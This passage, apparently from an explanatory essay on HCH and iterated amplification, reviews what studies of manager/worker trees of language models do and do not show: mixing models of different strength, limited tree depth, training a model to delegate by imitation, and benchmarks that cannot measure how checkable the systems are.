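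In HCH the same person does every job, but trees of language models often combine different models. Anthropic's research system and the main tests of the recursive system used different models at different levels. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models on the web research tasks, centralized teams with a weak manager and strong workers did better than teams with a strong manager and weak workers.

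The trees tested were also very small. The recursive system went at most three levels deep, compared with ten in Christiano and cousin_it's tree, and the teams had at most one manager and a handful of workers. Nobody knows whether more depth would keep helping, as it did for GPT-5, for another seven levels, or whether small errors would build up as they did for Qwen3-Coder. Results from teams of nine can't answer this, particularly since much of their overhead comes from all the workers talking to each other, which a tree avoids.

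Only one of the models had training for this kind of work. In the study of the recursive system, researchers trained a small model on 1,000 runs by a larger one. Its scores on the four long-text tasks rose by a median of 28%, even though the training tasks were unrelated to them. This is some evidence that models can learn to delegate by imitation, though the small model learned from another model and in a single round, unlike in iterated amplification.

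Finally, researchers choose benchmark tasks because someone already knows the answer or a program can check it. HCH is meant for questions where neither is true. The scores also don't measure how much a person would have to read to find a mistake, so they don't show whether pointers and conversations make real systems harder to check. Ought's experiments with judges came closer to that problem, since the judges had to assess claims about a review they had not read. But Ought could score them only because its experts had read the whole review, which was about a page long.
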